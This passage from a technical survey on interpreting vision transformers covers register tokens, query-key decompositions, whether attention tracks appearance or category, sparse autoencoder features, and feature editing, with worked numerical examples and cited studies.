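To fix this, Darcet and colleagues added a few extra tokens, called registers, to the input. Registers don't correspond to any part of the image, and the network discards them at the end. When they retrained three kinds of vision transformer with registers, the high-norm patch tokens disappeared, and the attention maps became smooth and centred on objects. One register was enough to remove the visible artefacts, though they used four. DINOv2's accuracy on ImageNet rose slightly, from 84.3% to 84.8%, and a method that finds objects without labels improved from 35.3 to 55.4 on one dataset. The same method did slightly worse with registers in OpenCLIP, an open-source counterpart of CLIP.

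Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, got much the same effect without retraining. In a version of OpenCLIP, they found fewer than ten units in the feed-forward network of one layer that had consistently high activations on the tokens about to become outliers. To move the outliers, they copied each unit's highest activation to a new position and set the unit to zero everywhere else. They could arrange the bright spots on the attention map in the shape of a heart, or send them all to an added blank token outside the image. With the added token, OpenCLIP's accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 71.3%. Setting the units to zero without moving their activations lowered accuracy by about 20 points, so the network needs the outliers somewhere.

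The researchers also tested CLIP on pictures of objects with a misleading word written on top. The word caused CLIP to misclassify 50.5% of the pictures. When the researchers moved the outliers onto the patches with the writing, the share fell to 7.5%, about as low as when they painted over the word. A patch that becomes an outlier loses its own content, so a bright spot on an attention map can mark a part of the image that the network no longer uses.

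Clean attention maps did not always match objects better. Jiang and colleagues turned the last layer's maps into outlines and measured their overlap with the true objects. The original DINOv2 scored 38.3, compared with 38.9 with the added token and 33.9 with trained registers. On OpenCLIP, the added token raised the score from 34.7 to 40.0.

Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, repeated the original experiments and extended them to more networks. They confirmed the main results for the largest DINOv2, but also found high-norm tokens in several smaller networks, including the base version of OpenCLIP. They found that an attention map can have a dominant bright spot without a matching high-norm token, as in the large version of DINOv2, one size below the largest. Checking the lengths of the token vectors is therefore not enough to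 rule out artefacts in a map.

The pattern also changed in Swin and PVT, networks that shrink the grid of tokens from stage to stage. In Swin, high-norm tokens clustered on meaningful parts of the image and were slightly better than normal tokens for predicting the image's class (76.2% against 74.1%). In PVT, they were worse (63.5% against 69.3%), but a probe could always tell where in the image they were. The definition of outliers may explain part of this, because the researchers counted the top 2% of tokens by norm as outliers in every network, including those without a distinct high-norm group. Only DINOv2 had published versions with registers, so the researchers could not test whether registers fixed the problem in the other networks.

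Registers can also make an attention map cleaner but less faithful. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, studied four sizes of DINOv2 with registers. In the last layer, the class token attended mostly to patches in the two smaller models and more to registers in the two larger ones. The researchers then cut off one kind of token in that layer and compared the class token's output with its normal output. Patches alone reproduced the normal output almost perfectly in the smaller models, but the match broke down in the larger ones, where a classifier trained on the normal output did poorly on the patch-only output. For one picture with a clean, sensible-looking map, the patch-only output was almost perpendicular to the normal output, with a cosine similarity of −0.009.

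In those networks, a map of the class token's attention to the patches omits most of the class token's input. Lappe and Giese saw a similar effect in large networks without registers, where the class token keeps its own earlier contents from layer to layer and so acts as a register itself. The registers get their information from the image in earlier layers, so the network still relies on patches, but the last layer's map doesn't show this. Rollout could in principle trace this indirect reliance, since it also multiplies the weights through the registers, but it would still not account for the value vectors or the output class.

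## Shared features or shared category: what attention weights follow

Attention weights can follow a rule even when they are a poor guide to what a network relies on. Suppose a patch on a car door gives high weights to a few other patches. The weights may be high because those patches share its colour and texture (a feature-level explanation) or because they belong to the same car or to other cars (a category-level explanation). Patches of a car usually look alike, so an attention map rarely shows which explanation is right.

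### Splitting the score into pairs

Written out in terms of the tokens, the score that patch $i$ gives patch $j$ before the softmax is

$$s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j = x_i^\top W_q^\top W_k\, x_j = x_i^\top M\, x_j ,$$

where $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the tokens entering the layer and $M = W_q^\top W_k$ is one learned matrix. If $M$ left every vector unchanged, the score would simply measure how similar the two tokens are. Training can produce many other matrices, including ones that give high scores to dissimilar tokens.

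To see what a given $M$ does, Pan, Philip and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers*, applied singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple parts:

$$M = \sum_n \sigma_n\, u_n v_n^\top, \qquad s_{ij} = \sum_n \sigma_n\, (x_i \cdot u_n)(v_n \cdot x_j).$$

Each part consists of a query direction $u_n$, a key direction $v_n$ and a strength $\sigma_n$. Tokens that point along $u_n$ give high scores to tokens that point along $v_n$, so each part acts as a rule of the form "this kind of token attends to that kind". In one part from the network DINO, $u_n$ responded to animal faces and $v_n$ to eyes, noses and mouths. A part also gives a positive score when the two tokens point opposite to $u_n$ and $v_n$, so it contains a second rule for those opposite directions.

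*SVD-Attention* (2026) points out that a head has at most as many pairs as its query vectors have entries. That limit is 64 in the base-size vision transformer. The pairs are more meaningful than the individual entries of queries and keys, because doubling every query and halving every key changes all the entries but not the scores or the pairs.

The cosine similarity between $u_n$ and $v_n$ shows what kind of attention rule the pair encodes. Tokens attend to tokens like themselves if the similarity is 1, to tokens of an unrelated kind if it is 0, and to tokens of an opposite kind if it is negative.

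Pan and colleagues leave out the constant (bias) vectors that many networks add to queries and keys. A constant $b$ added to every query contributes $b \cdot k_j$ to the score. This term depends only on patch $j$, so a large value draws attention to that patch from all the others. Neither similarity nor category would explain this effect, and neither would explain the attention paid to high-norm tokens in CLIP. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) reports that a few tokens draw a large share of the attention from all the others in layers 11 to 13.

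### An example with four patches

Take a picture with a red car door, a black car tyre, a red boat hull and a black boat engine. Give each token four entries, for red, black, car and boat:

- door: (1, 0, 1, 0)
- tyre: (0, 1, 1, 0)
- hull: (1, 0, 0, 1)
- engine: (0, 1, 0, 1)

The door belongs to the same object as the tyre but differs from it in colour. It has the same colour as the hull, which belongs to a different object. The door's plain similarity to each is the same, since both dot products equal 1.

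Now compare three heads, all with $\sigma = 2$. The colour head has the pairs red–red and black–black, the object head has car–car and boat–boat, and the context head has only the pair car–boat. For the door, the colour head gives scores of 2, 0, 2 and 0. Leaving out the scaling by $\sqrt{d}$, the softmax turns these into weights of 0.44, 0.06, 0.44 and 0.06. The door's weights in all three heads are:

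| Head | Door | Tyre | Hull | Engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.06 |
| Object | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Context | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Average of colour and object | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.06 |

If the picture contained only the door and the engine, the colour head and the object head would both give weights of 0.88 and 0.12, so we need the tyre and the hull to tell them apart. The last row shows a danger of averaging over heads, because the averaged weights seem to follow a rule of plain similarity that neither head follows.

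Real tokens don't have labelled entries, and the model has to compute a "car" direction from the image. In the first layer, a token holds only its own patch's pixels and position, so a head can follow category only as far as a single patch reveals it. Later tokens combine information from many patches, so two of them can be similar because both encode "car", even if their colours differ. Attending to similar tokens can therefore mean matching colour in an early layer and category in a late one.

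### Evidence for similar looks

Mehrani and Tsotsos (2023) make the strongest claim for similarity in *Self-attention in vision transformers performs perceptual grouping, not attention*. They argue that attention scores measure how alike two tokens are, so attention should group similar tokens, much as people group similar shapes. They tested this on 1,800 synthetic images, each with four rows of small figures. The rows alternated between two groups that differed in one property: hue, saturation, lightness, shape, orientation or size.

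They measured the output of each attention step, which combines the weights with the value vectors, instead of the weights themselves. For each output channel, they averaged the values over each group of figures and computed a grouping index,

$$GI = \frac{|A_1 - A_2|}{A_1 + A_2},$$

where $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the two averages. Averages of 0.6 and 0.4 give an index of 0.2. In the base-size vision transformer, the mean index exceeded 0.2 at every layer and for every property, and it exceeded 0.6 for hue in the first layer. Networks from four other families also had an index clearly above 0 in nearly all layers.

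These results give weaker support to the similarity account than the paper's title suggests. The index ignores the sign of the difference, so even random variation between the groups would push it above 0. It would also be the same whether red and blue figures attended only to their own color or only to the other, because the two averages would just swap places. Nearly all the groups differed only in simple visual properties, so the experiment offered no category for the attention to follow.

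Yeh, Chen and colleagues (2023) looked at the weights more directly with their tool *AttentionViz*, which plots the queries and keys of many images together so that a query lies close to the keys it scores highly. In a vision transformer with 32 × 32-pixel patches, they searched the plots of all 144 heads using synthetic colour and brightness gradients. One head grouped patches by hue and another by brightness, wherever they were in the image. On images of wave patterns, a third head grouped patches by frequency and angle. The attention weights on individual images agreed with the plots.

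Some heads also attended by position. Four heads in layers 1 and 2 attended to the neighbouring patch on the left, right, top or bottom, and heads in layers 3 and 4 attended along entire rows or columns. These heads do not select patches by appearance or category, but they will often attend to patches of the same object because an object's patches are next to each other.

Yeh and colleagues picked these heads by eye and tested them on images without objects. Their work shows that some heads match simple visual properties, but not how common such heads are or how they behave on photographs. One expert they interviewed suggested placing the same striped patch in two contexts, such as a zebra and an umbrella, and checking whether its attention changes. A head that matches texture alone should give the same scores between striped patches in both pictures.

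### From early layers to late layers

Pan and colleagues tested 16 vision transformers from six families on 2,001 photographs from the Odd-One-Out collection. Each photograph shows a group of similar objects and one that stands out. For one patch on the odd object and one on the similar objects, they measured how much attention went to the same kind of object, the other kind and the background. In most of the networks, attention to the same kind dominated in early layers, and the shares going to the other kind and the background grew with depth.

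Pan and colleagues interpret this as a change from grouping to gathering context. The growing attention to the odd object could instead be a change from matching looks to matching category, although this would not explain the growing attention to the background. Mehrani and Tsotsos, who used the same collection, explain that all the objects in a photograph belong to one category and that the odd one differs in properties such as colour, texture or size. With one green apple among red ones, attention from a red apple to another red apple counts as "same object", but attention from a red apple to the green one counts as "different object", even though both are apples.

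The background's share of attention can also depend on its area. If the background fills 75% of a photograph, a head that spreads its weights evenly gives it 75% of the attention. Many late heads in the original vision transformer spread their weights widely, which would raise the background's share even if they did not weight context more heavily.

The singular pairs avoid both problems because they come from the network's weights, not from photographs. Pan and colleagues averaged the cosine similarity between $u_n$ and $v_n$ over each layer's pairs, weighted by each pair's strength $\sigma_n$. For example, two pairs with strengths of 3 and 1 and cosines of 0.8 and 0 have an average of 0.6. The measured average was high in early layers and fell with depth, in some networks to 0. Typical pairs in late layers linked a fish to the person holding it, or the background to food.

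A weakness of this measure is that it counts a strong pair fully even if real tokens rarely point in its directions, a possibility that *SVD-Attention* also raises. Tokens in these networks tend to resemble each other in general. When Pan and colleagues used that resemblance as a baseline, the preference for similar tokens shrank, but the trend with depth remained.

The researchers also tested the pairs on ADE20K, a collection of labelled scenes. For each pair, they took the five images with the strongest interaction and checked whether $u_n$ and $v_n$ highlighted the same object. The probability that they did was higher in early layers than in late ones, and it differed widely between networks.

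### The effect of training

The average cosine rose again in the last few layers of several networks, most of which had learned without labels or by imitating another network. The clearest case is SimMIM, which learns by filling in hidden parts of images. Its late layers attended more to similar tokens again, but this pattern disappeared after further training on classification. Pan and colleagues suggest that filling in missing patches rewards consistency between tokens, while classification rewards collecting different kinds of evidence. This explanation is incomplete, since the largest standard vision transformers also showed the late rise and the encoder of I-JEPA, which learns without labels, did not.

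*Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) adds position to the analysis. It splits each token into an overall average, a positional part and a content part. Suppose the tokens at one grid position average (2, 1) over many images and all tokens average (1, 1). The positional part is then (1, 0), and a token of (2, 4) at that position has the content part (0, 3). Combining this split with the singular pairs shows how much of each score comes from content–content, content–position and position–position interactions.

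The study compared a transformer trained on labels with the label-free DINOv2 on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. In both models, most of the interaction was between content and content or between content and position, and individual heads specialised in one type of interaction. DINOv2 made more use of combinations of content and position. As in the earlier study, query and key directions in both were well aligned in early layers and nearly perpendicular in deep ones. But "content" covers everything that varies from image to image at a given position, including colour and category, so the method cannot show which of these a content head follows.

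### Does the network encode which patches belong together?

For attention to follow objects, the tokens must carry information about which patches share an object. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (Li, Salehi and colleagues, 2025) tests this with a probe on pairs of patches from ADE20K. The probe computes $x^\top W y + b$ from two tokens and predicts whether their patches belong to the same object. An attention score has the same form, so a head could in principle compute something similar. Always answering "different" would be right for 72.6% of the pairs.

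| Network | How it learned | Best probe accuracy | Depth of best layer (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | matching different views of an image | 90.2% | 0.78 |
| ViT-Large | class labels | 84.2% | 0.39 |
| CLIP ViT-Large | matching images to captions | 82.9% | 0.65 |
| MAE ViT-Large | filling in hidden patches | 76.3% | 0.13 |

The networks are similar in design, so the differences probably come mostly from training. On DINOv2-Large, the probe also beat one that first assigned each patch to a class and then compared the classes, so the tokens carried more than class information.

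Li and colleagues then made a picture that resembles the four-patch example, with two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. In DINOv2's early layers, the probe linked patches with similar surfaces, including patches of car and boat hull. In the middle layers it linked patches of the same individual car, and in the late layers it linked all the red cars to each other. This suggests a progression from appearance to individual object to category, but it comes from one picture and shows what a probe can extract from the tokens, not what the attention weights do.

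Li and colleagues also compared the probe's scores with the attention weights in the next layer, using a similar picture with two identical cars and a boat. The correlations in two middle layers were positive but weak, at 0.163 and 0.201, so the same-object signal accounted for only about 3% to 4% of the variation in the weights. They expected this, because attention does many things besides grouping objects. They did not report how well similar colour or texture predicted the same weights.

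Distance accounts for part of the same-object signal. *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (Singal, 2026) found that the probe's probability of linking two patches on the same object fell as they got further apart. In DINOv3, DINOv2's successor, it fell from 0.74 for patches up to 3 steps apart on the grid to 0.50 for patches 22 to 32 steps apart on the largest objects. The probability levelled off instead of dropping to zero.

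Singal also looked at pairs of patches on two different objects. The probe recognised them as different 12 to 13 percentage points less often when the objects belonged to the same class. The gap was 12.6 points after matching the pairs by distance and 13.1 after matching them by object size. A classifier that used only the cosine similarity of the two tokens had a gap of 4.8 points in DINOv2 and 6.0 in DINOv3, so the tokens seem to carry class information beyond their overall similarity. But cosine similarity treats all directions in the token alike, while a trained probe can favour a few, perhaps including ones for colour. The comparison therefore doesn't rule out that objects of the same class look alike in the features those directions encode.

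The two studies also disagree about what happens in later layers. In DINOv2, Singal's class gap peaked at 13.5 points halfway through the network and fell to 4.0 at the end, whereas the red cars became harder to tell apart towards the end. Identical cars are an extreme case, so the larger set of scenes is probably the better guide to ordinary photographs.

### What would separate looks from category

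The main obstacle to telling the two accounts apart is that they usually predict the same weights. Adeli, Ahn and colleagues (2023), in *Affinity-based Attention in Self-supervised Transformers Predicts Dynamics of Object Grouping in Humans*, note that in transformers trained without labels, the patches most similar to a given patch are likely to be on the same object. In photographs, then, a head that follows only colour will look much like one that follows objects.

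A fair test needs many pairs like the door and the tyre, which share an object but not a colour, and many like the door and the hull, which share a colour but not an object. Rendered scenes could supply them, since the cartoon birds in FunnyBirds already have parts that vary independently. With photographs, researchers could recolour objects or match pairs by distance and size, as Singal did. They should measure similarity in appearance from the pixels, because similarity between late tokens may already reflect category. They should also analyse each head separately and predict the scores before the softmax, because the weights after it also depend on the other patches. In the four-patch example, removing the hull from the picture raises the door's weight on itself in the colour head from 0.44 to 0.79, although the head's rule hasn't changed.

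None of these studies compared how well similar looks and shared category predict the same attention weights. The closest comparison is in the appendix of Li and colleagues' paper, where the trained probe identified same-object pairs better than cosine similarity, the plain dot product or the network's own query-key score. But it uses attention to predict objects rather than objects to predict attention. The printed formulas for the three simpler predictors also have a minus sign that would make similar patches count as *less* likely to share an object. Unless that is a misprint, the comparison was unfair to those predictors.

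The evidence so far is mixed. Some early heads attend to tokens with similar colour, texture or position, and the preference for similar tokens weakens with depth in most networks, especially those trained to classify. It is still unclear whether attention in the later layers follows category or context.

Learned features offer another way to answer the question for a single head. If each token is a sum of features $d_f$ with amounts $a_{if}$, the score splits into one term for every pair of features:

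$$s_{ij} = \sum_{f,g} a_{if}\, a_{jg}\; d_f^\top M\, d_g .$$

In the colour head, the door's score of 2 for the hull comes entirely from the red-red term, and the car and boat features contribute nothing. Related work has concentrated on language models. Kamath and colleagues (2025) traced attention in them through feature interactions, and *Beyond Components* (2025) uses singular directions as units of explanation in text-generating transformers. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) cites both Kamath and colleagues and the vision study by Pan and colleagues.

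For images, the answer would depend on how accurately the features are labelled. If a feature labelled "car" actually responded to any shiny red surface, the calculation would count an effect of colour as an effect of category.

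## Learned sparse features: where they fire and what causes them to fire

Splitting an attention score into terms for "red" and "car" requires directions in the activations that represent red and car. Individual neurons, the entries of a token's vector, are poor candidates because one neuron tends to respond to several unrelated patterns. The usual explanation is that a network represents more patterns than it has neurons, so the patterns have to share neurons. Sparse autoencoders are designed to separate these patterns.

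### Splitting a token into sparse features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a finished network, which they leave unchanged. For a vision transformer, the input is a single token $h$ from one layer. An encoder turns it into a much longer list of numbers $z$, called the sparse code, and a decoder tries to rebuild the token from that list:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(h - b)\big), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d\, z + b .$$

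$W_e$ and $W_d$ are learned matrices and $b$ is a learned offset. Each entry $z_k$ is the activation of one learned feature, and the matching column of $W_d$, written $w_k$, is the direction that the feature adds to the token. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \|h - \hat{h}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1 .$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt token. The second penalises the sum of the feature activations, which pushes most of them to zero.

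Suppose the token is (3, 4), the offset is zero, and three features have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The codes (3, 4, 0) and (0, 0, 5) both reconstruct the token exactly. With $\lambda$ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.7 for the first code and 0.5 for the second, so training pushes toward the code with one active feature. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest activations. An autoencoder for CLIP tokens with 768 entries may have 24,576 features.

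The features are numbered but not named, so a researcher names one by finding the images and patches that activate it most and looking for what they have in common. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) tested whether this works better for features than for neurons by having raters judge 640 examples per layer without knowing which were which. Both the researchers and 16 people from outside the field found the features more interpretable at every layer. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) also found that individual units in models such as CLIP came closer to having a single meaning.

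### Firing on one patch because of another

A feature can fire on a patch that doesn't contain what it responds to, because attention moves content between patches. Naming a feature from its most active patches can therefore be misleading. For example, a feature might fire on a patch of bare floor because earlier layers have added 3 units to the floor's token from a patch of spilled pills and 3 units from a frowning face. If the floor's own pixels add nothing and the feature has a threshold of 4, its activation is 3 + 3 − 4 = 2. Removing either the pills or the face would reduce the activation to 0. A heatmap of the feature's activations would mark only the floor.

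Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, describe a similar feature, which they labelled "Despair", in a large CLIP vision transformer. Its highest activation in one picture is on the background, but it fires only when spilled pills and a frowning face appear together.

Causal Feature Explanation (CaFE) computes a saliency map for a learned feature instead of a class. It uses relevance propagation for transformers to trace the feature's activation $z_k$ back through the encoder, then through the transformer's layers to the input patches. Other saliency methods can replace relevance propagation. Integrated Gradients, for example, can use $z_k$ in place of the class score $f_c$.

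The maps often changed what a feature seemed to mean. A "roaring face" feature turned out to need eyes and a nose as well as an open mouth. A follow-up paper, *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (Kim, Han and Kwak, 2026), shows a feature whose most active patches look arbitrary. The saliency maps mark three round objects in one picture, two dogs and a person in another, and the digit 3 on a ball in a third, so the paper names the feature "Three".

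Han and colleagues inspected the first 100 features in each layer and counted those that fired away from their evidence. They found few before layer 9, and all of those were features of the class token, which has no position in the image. The share peaked at about 14% in layer 22. They acknowledge that their judgements are subjective, but the count suggests that activation maps are adequate for most features and seriously misleading for some.

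They ran the insertion test on the maps, adding patches to a blank image and measuring the feature's activation instead of the class probability. Adding patches in the order CaFE ranked them recovered the activation faster than ranking them by their own activations, and relevance propagation did better than Integrated Gradients, KernelSHAP and plain gradients. Both papers plot these results without giving the scores, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge. The first paper describes a large advantage across the layers, and the follow-up describes a general one.

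Insertion shows that the chosen patches are enough to activate the feature, but not that each is necessary. Confirming that the "roaring face" feature needs eyes would require removing the eyes from a picture and checking whether the feature still activates. Insertion also starts from a blank image, so its results, like patch-removal scores, may be affected by unusual inputs.

Here the autoencoder identifies the concept, and the saliency method locates it in the image. The name "Despair" doesn't show which pixels led to it, while a saliency map for the class might highlight the pills without showing that the network combines them with a face. Combining the two methods also offers a way around the obstacle that limited ConEx to convolutional networks, because the map no longer assumes that a token describes the patch beneath it.

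### A few tokens carry most of the signal

Concept heatmaps usually colour each patch by how well its token matches a concept vector $v_c$, using the dot product $s_c(z) = z \cdot v_c$, where $z$ now stands for the token. Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, measured how many of these scores are meaningful by comparing tokens inside a concept's labelled region with tokens from images without the concept.

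Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, a model that processes images and text, was tested on photographs with labelled surfaces from the OpenSurfaces collection. Even at the best layer, only about 40% of the tokens inside the labelled regions scored above the 98th percentile of the tokens from other images, so most of the labelled area was hard to tell from background. Still, most images with the concept had at least one token above that percentile. Heatmaps also wrongly highlighted areas without the concept. In a picture of a dog reflected in a car mirror, the heatmap for "person" lit up on the dog.

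Goldberg and colleagues call these extreme tokens SuperActivators. Their detector reports a concept if the strongest token in the image exceeds a threshold set on separate validation images. The alternatives averaged all tokens, used only the class token, or asked the model directly whether the concept was present. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases found, with 1 being a perfect score.

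| Images | Average of all tokens | Class token | Asking the model | Strongest token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Pascal | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| OpenSurfaces | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.57 |

Averaging scores over all patches works badly for small objects. Suppose a bird covers 10 of 196 patches, of which four score 8 and six score 1, and the other patches score 0. The average is 38/196, or 0.19. A picture without a bird in which every patch scores 0.3 has a higher average, although its strongest patch is far weaker.

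Taking the maximum could work even if most of the region had a clear signal, so the researchers also varied the threshold. For most concepts, detection was best when only the top 5% to 10% of in-concept activations passed the threshold. Lower thresholds let in too many tokens from images without the concept. A fixed 10% cut-off beat the strongest alternative on seven of eight image and text datasets.

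They trace the effect to attention heads that compare tokens along the concept direction and add more of the same direction to the output, much like the car–car pair in the object head. If $s_i$ is the concept score of token $i$, one such step gives

$$s_i' = s_i + \lambda \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, s_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(\gamma s_i s_j)}{\sum_l \exp(\gamma s_i s_l)},$$

where $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ are the strengths of the comparison and the output. Take ten tokens, one with a score of 2, one with 1 and eight with 0, and set $\gamma$ = 0.5 and $\lambda$ = 1. After one step the scores are 2.97, 1.57 and 0.30. The gap between the top two has grown from 1 to 1.39, and the next gap from 1 to 1.27, so the strongest token pulls away fastest. After many steps nearly all the attention goes to the most extreme tokens, and the strong scores even out again relative to their size. Removing heads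 of this kind shrank the gap between strong and ordinary tokens more than removing random heads did. The theory doesn't explain where the first token's initial lead comes from.

This is a reason to leave heatmap patches blank when they fall below a tested threshold. But a strongly activated token is evidence only that the concept is somewhere in the image, and the "Despair" feature shows that the token may be away from the concept itself. Goldberg and colleagues therefore still used saliency methods to locate concepts, but had them explain similarity to the average of the image's own SuperActivators instead of similarity to the general concept vector. With the general vector, overlap with the labelled regions on COCO had an F1 of 0.35 to 0.49, depending on the method. Using the SuperActivator average matched or improved the F1 for all nine methods.

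It also gave better insertion and deletion scores, but that comparison is less fair. Each score tracks similarity to its own target, and a target made from the image's tokens is probably easier to match than a direction learned from many images.

Sparse autoencoder features were an exception to the main result. Detection with them was competitive but hardly depended on how much of the tail the researchers kept, probably because training had already set most weak activations to zero.

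### Editing a feature and watching the output

A saliency map for a feature shows what activates it, but not whether the prediction relies on it. That takes an edit to the feature itself. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, use the rule

$$h' = h + (\gamma - 1)\, z_k\, w_k ,$$

where $\gamma$ = 1 leaves the token as it was, $\gamma$ = 0 removes the feature and larger values strengthen it. If $h$ is (3.2, 4.1), $z_k$ is 5 and $w_k$ is (0.6, 0.8), removing the feature leaves (0.2, 0.1). Replacing the whole token with the decoder's output would also have discarded whatever the autoencoder failed to rebuild, and the output might have changed for that reason alone.

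Researchers have tried such edits on CLIP and DINOv2. When they lowered a CLIP feature that fired on blue feathers, a classifier on top of CLIP changed its prediction from blue jay to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. When they suppressed a "sand" feature in every patch of a picture in DINOv2, a classifier that labels each patch switched from sand to "earth, ground" or "water", and the labels elsewhere hardly changed. These edits directly test whether the classifiers rely on the features, and the results were sensible, but the examples were hand-picked.

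*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* reports a related test on 1,500 ImageNet photographs. For each photograph, the researchers selected the features in each layer that seemed to matter most for the class, then measured how much of the class score remained when they kept only those features. Averaged over selections of different sizes, 94% of the score remained for a vision transformer trained on labels, 85% for DINOv2 and 82% for CLIP. With selected neurons, 61%, 43% and 32% remained, and with random features, 27% to 30%. Removing the selected features lowered the score by more than 99%, but removing random features lowered it by 78% to 90%, so the removal test separated good selections from bad ones less clearly.

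Editing a feature can also help identify what it represents. Two features may fire on the same feathers, one for the presence of a pattern and one for its density, so their most active patches would look alike. Gu and colleagues turn a feature down and up, use a decoder to convert the edited patch tokens back into pictures, and compare the results. One feature seemed to involve pale tail feathers, but it could also have followed the tail's pose or whether the bird was flying. Turning it up made the tail whiter.

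To measure whether this helps, they took 1,000 features for each combination of network and dataset and gave GPT-5.6-Terra, a language model that accepts images, different kinds of evidence about each one. The model then had to pick which of two similar new images activated the feature more. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. These are the results for features from DINOv3, in percent:

| Evidence | NABirds | CUB | Cars | ImageNet |
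|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written description | 62.8 | 59.0 | 61.5 | 74.1 |
| Most active images | 66.3 | 64.3 | 67.4 | 74.7 |
| Most active images and edited pictures | 68.2 | 65.4 | 68.4 | 71.4 |
| Most and least active images | 73.0 | 70.3 | 73.2 | 76.9 |
| All three kinds of picture | 74.8 | 71.4 | 74.3 | 76.2 |

When the model already had the other images, adding edited pictures raised accuracy by one to two points on birds and cars but lowered it by 0.7 points on ImageNet. Images in which the feature was weak helped much more, and finding them requires only the activations. A written description raised accuracy only 9 to 13 points above guessing on the bird and car datasets, which is worrying for concept-based explanations.

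The edits were also imprecise. Editing a patch feature moved it in the intended direction in 64.4% of cases. Gu and colleagues edited class-token features through a combination of patch features, and these moved in the intended direction in 87.0% of cases. They attribute the remaining errors to limits of the autoencoder and the picture decoder, so a change in a decoded picture may not always reflect the feature.

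### Features that depend on the training run

An autoencoder may not learn the features a person would choose, and a second run from different random weights may produce different ones. For example, a token for a red car door might be (1, 0, 1, 0), with entries for red, black, car and boat. Separate "red" and "car" features rebuild it with activations of 1 and 1, a total of 2. A single "red car" feature with the direction (0.71, 0, 0.71, 0) rebuilds it with an activation of 1.41, so the penalty on total activation is lower for the blend. An autoencoder can't hold a feature for every blend, and which ones it learns may depend on chance. An analyst studying whether a head follows colour or category could find that the features have merged the two.

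*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) cites five studies that describe autoencoder features as unstable or fragile. Kim, Han and Kwak also mention reports of instability and a proposed remedy, which restricts the features' directions to mixtures of real activations. To trace concepts between layers, they instead used the centres of activation clusters, which also reconstructed the activations more accurately in most layers. A simple precaution would be to train the autoencoder several times and rely only on features that reappear.

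### Features without names

Many features have no obvious name, even within one run. The raters in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* had the most trouble with the middle layers, where features responded to things like the narrow space between two objects or a vanishing point.

Chiaburu and colleagues automatically named features and scored the names. A captioning model described each cell of a 4 × 4 grid over an image, and a language model proposed a name for the feature from the captions and the feature's activations. The language model then predicted the feature's activations on new images from only the name and the new captions, and the score was the correlation between predicted and true activations. Average scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43 across 27 combinations of autoencoder, network and dataset, although the autoencoders explained 89% to 99% of the variance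 in the networks' activations.

The captions may partly explain the poor results, because they lose detail and can cut an object in half. The autoencoders also differed greatly in how sparse they were. In the basic version, about half of the features were active at a time, and scores ranged from 0.15 to 0.35. A version with fewer than 1% active scored 0.28 to 0.43, but one with about 20% active scored lowest, at 0.02 to 0.16, so sparsity alone doesn't predict whether a feature can be named.

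The naming score also did not agree with an established measure that tests whether a feature has a single meaning by comparing the images that activate it. Chiaburu and colleagues checked their score against survey responses from 16 people, and the two correlated at 0.62 over 14 images. With so few images, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87. The survey also covered only two features, "branches" and "water", which are easier to name than a vanishing point.

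## Features that change during training and between layers

A sparse autoencoder or concept probe describes one layer of a network at one moment. A "striped" direction that an analyst finds in layer 6 may mean something else in layer 9, or in a later version of the network that developers have trained further or adapted to a new task.

### A feature that survives while its probe fails

Suppose a layer has two activations, and the network encodes stripes along the direction (1, 0) and grass along (0, 1). Between two checkpoints (copies of the network saved during training), both directions rotate by 90 degrees, so the network now encodes stripes along (0, 1) and grass along (−1, 0).

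| Picture | Stripes | Grass | Early activations | Late activations | Old probe on the late network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra on grass | 4 | 3 | (4, 3) | (−3, 4) | −3 |
| Zebra on sand | 3 | 0 | (3, 0) | (0, 3) | 0 |
| Deer in a meadow | 1 | 4 | (1, 4) | (−4, 1) | −4 |
| House with a lawn | 0 | 1 | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | −1 |

The old probe reads the first activation and labels a picture striped if the value is above 2. It classifies all four pictures correctly on the early network but labels none of them striped on the late network, where its readings have a rank correlation of exactly 0 with the true amount of stripes. A new probe that reads the second activation classifies every picture correctly, so the late network still contains the information. If the later layers have also changed so that the zebra score uses the second activation, the predictions stay the same.

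A saliency map doesn't have this problem, because researchers recompute it for each checkpoint and don't use a stored direction. In the example, the zebra score is the same function of the pixels at both checkpoints, so its gradient map is also the same.

However, a saliency map can't show whether the network uses the same feature throughout training. Suppose it recognised zebras by their stripes early in training and by their body shape later. Both maps could mark the animal and look much alike. To detect the change, a tester would have to alter the picture, for instance by recolouring the zebra plain brown, and compare how far the class score falls at each checkpoint.

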